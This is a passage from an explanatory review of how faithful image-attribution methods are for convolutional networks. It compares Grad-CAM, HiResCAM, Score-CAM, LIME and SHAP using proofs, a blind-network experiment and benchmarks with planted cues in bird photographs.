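To rule this out, Rao and colleagues passed the photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own output layer. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. The score for the top-left photograph can't depend on the bottom-right one, so any attribution of that score to the bottom-right photograph must be wrong.

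The gradient methods were almost perfect, since the gradients in the disconnected photographs are exactly zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both corners. For example, let a single feature map respond equally to both photographs, and let the output layer read only the top-left cell, with a gradient of 1. The average gradient over the four cells is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives

$$0.25 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

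and half of the map's brightness lies in a cell that the output ignores.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already identified the averaging as the cause. Their method, HiResCAM, skips it and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

$$H_{ij}^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\,A_{ij}^k .$$

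In the example, this gives 4 in the top-left cell and zero elsewhere. The formula is gradient × input at the last layer.

If the last feature maps feed directly into one fully connected layer, the class score is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{k,i,j} w_{ij}^{c,k} A_{ij}^k .$$

The gradients are the weights $w_{ij}^{c,k}$, so HiResCAM shows exactly what each cell adds to the score. Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights with their average, which can highlight cells that add nothing.

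Grad-CAM already matches CAM on networks with global average pooling, and Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM gives the same map too, apart from scale. These networks include ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, and the objection doesn't apply to plain CAM on them. On networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG16, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to follow the network. Most of the comparisons on CUB-200 used ResNets, so gradient averaging can't explain Grad-CAM's errors in them. Gradient averaging could affect Grad-CAM on Rao and colleagues' ResNet18 only because they gave each photograph its own output layer.

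Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to make Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce different maps. They then asked crowd workers to compare 250 pairs of maps for everyday photographs. For most classes, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the labelled object. On the ResNet-34, Grad-CAM also overlapped the object outlines slightly better (31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM), although HiResCAM is provably more faithful on that network. Draelos and Carin conclude that nobody should use overlap to judge whether an explanation is correct.

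They do accept overlap as a test of the network when the map is guaranteed to follow it. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses overlap for this purpose, comparing Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps with annotated lesions in 49 retinal images to see whether a network attends to signs of disease. But the network is a transformer, and the maps come from a layer with further processing after it, so the proof doesn't apply. Poor overlap could result from a problem with either the map or the network.

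In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG16-like network that cannot use the bottom of the image. They fixed at zero the weights applied to the lower 9 of the 14 rows in its last feature maps, so nothing in the bottom 54 of the photograph's 224 pixel rows can affect the output. The network still had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% without this restriction.

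They then made two sets of 100 images. Each image had one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the strip. For each map, they divided the norm of the values in the strip (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the norm of the whole map. This ratio would be 0.49 for a uniform map.

| Method | Two photographs joined | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
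| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Score-CAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM thus passes the scrambling test because its weights depend on the network, but it fails this one because its map still covers cells that the network does not use. Score-CAM has the same problem, although it uses no gradients, because it also gives each feature map a single weight for all positions.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, for a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive in unseen areas wherever the image isn't black. The proof shows less than the experiment because, with random weights, the sum in each cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average becomes positive only because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero.

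HiResCAM has a different error despite its perfect score. On the blind network, its enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, but the network is blind to only 24%. The remaining 37% can affect the output because each cell in the upper rows of the last layer depends on a wide area of the photograph. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells in the last feature maps, not to the pixels under the enlarged map. The same limit applies to plain CAM on a ResNet.

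### What LIME's scores converge to

None of these experiments included a superpixel method, but there is a mathematical analysis of LIME. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, study the default software, which hides each patch with a probability of 50%. They prove that LIME's scores settle on fixed values as the number of altered copies grows. If all copies have nearly equal weight, the score of patch $k$ approaches

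$$\phi_k = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid v_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[F]\big),$$

where $F$ is the network's output and $v_k = 1$ means that the patch is visible. This is twice the difference between the average output with the patch visible and the average over all copies. If the network can't see a patch, the two averages are equal and the score is zero. With enough copies, LIME should therefore avoid the mistake that Grad-CAM makes on a blind network.

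The same analysis shows how strongly the scores depend on where the patch boundaries fall. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a certain shape is completely visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one patch, that patch scores 1. If it spans $p$ patches, each scores about

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,p-1}} .$$

Two patches would score 0.5 each, and four would score 0.125 each. The scores drop even if only a sliver of the shape crosses a boundary. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME with its default 1,000 copies on handwritten digits, and the scores matched these predictions.

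This can make LIME rank a less important feature above a more important one. Garreau and Mardaoui also prove that LIME's scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of its scores for each. Suppose a woodpecker's complete crown adds 1 to the output and a wing bar adds 0.6. If the crown spans three patches and the wing bar lies in one, LIME gives each crown patch 0.25 and the wing bar 0.6. Shapley values would also rank the wing bar above each crown patch, which would get a third.

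Another problem is that the software, by default, fills a hidden patch with the patch's average colour. A uniformly red patch doesn't change when it is hidden, so it scores zero even if the network depends on the red crown.

The proof of convergence doesn't show that the usual number of copies is enough. The number it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ controls how quickly the weight of distant copies falls. At the default $\nu = 0.25$, the exponential factor alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. Far fewer copies may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't establish how many.

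LIME's explanations can also vary. According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), image noise can alter how superpixels form, which changes the areas LIME marks as relevant. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, reports that Tan and colleagues found three sources of uncertainty: the random choice of copies, how close the copies are to the original, and differences between the examples being explained.

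Garreau and Mardaoui also linked LIME to pixel attribution. For smooth enough networks, a patch's LIME score should resemble the sum of the integrated gradients inside it. They compared the five highest-scoring patches from each method on 1,000 images, dividing the number of shared patches by the number selected by either method. This ratio was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, but only 0.35 for the large InceptionV3 network on ImageNet photographs, where random selection would give about 0.05. The two methods therefore agree only partly on a realistic CNN, even when they score the same patches.

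### Cues planted in bird photographs

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021; not the Zhou of the CAM paper), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, compared all three families on networks that had to use a known cue. They chose pairs of bird species that a network trained on CUB-200 often confused, and collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr. They then assigned the labels at random, so a bird's appearance did not predict its label, and altered every photograph with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its hue. A ResNet-34 could do better than chance on unseen photographs only by detecting the alteration.

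Of 100 networks, 70 classified more than 95% of the test photographs correctly. In their maps, nearly all the attribution should lie where the alteration appears. For an unaltered photograph, it should lie where the alteration would have been, because its absence is the evidence for the negative label.

None of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would get 40%. Its success also depended heavily on the type of alteration. The methods often found a watermark more easily than the lack of one. LIME, for instance, can test the effect of hiding a watermark but not of adding one.

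Zhou and colleagues also tracked the maps during training. As accuracy rises, a network must be relying more on the cue, so the share of attribution on the cue should rise too. Only SHAP with watermarks showed this rise clearly. Making the cue more visible didn't consistently help the other methods.

The measure can give low scores to maps with a faint background, even when their brightest pixels are in the right place. Suppose the cue fills 5% of the image, and a map assigns 5 to each cue pixel and 1 to every other pixel. Only 21% of the map's total lies on the cue, but a test that used just the top 5% of pixels would give the map a perfect score. Some of the poor scores could therefore reflect diffuse noise rather than a wrong location, especially for gradient maps.

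The result also shows Grad-CAM errors that the proofs don't cover. Gradient averaging can't have caused them, because the networks were ResNets. Possible causes are the wide image area that feeds into each cell of the map and features that the two classes share.

Randomising the labels makes the known answer reliable. Yang (2019) also trained networks for which some features should matter more than others, and reports in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* that certain methods are more likely to highlight unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that the network may use the background alone if the object and its background both predict the label, in which case a map that ignores the object is correct.

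The planted cues are artefacts, and a method that misses a patch of blur might still find a red crown. But finding unexpected artefacts is one of the main reasons people use these maps. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run in which developers train a network that is guaranteed to use a known feature, then check that their chosen method highlights it.
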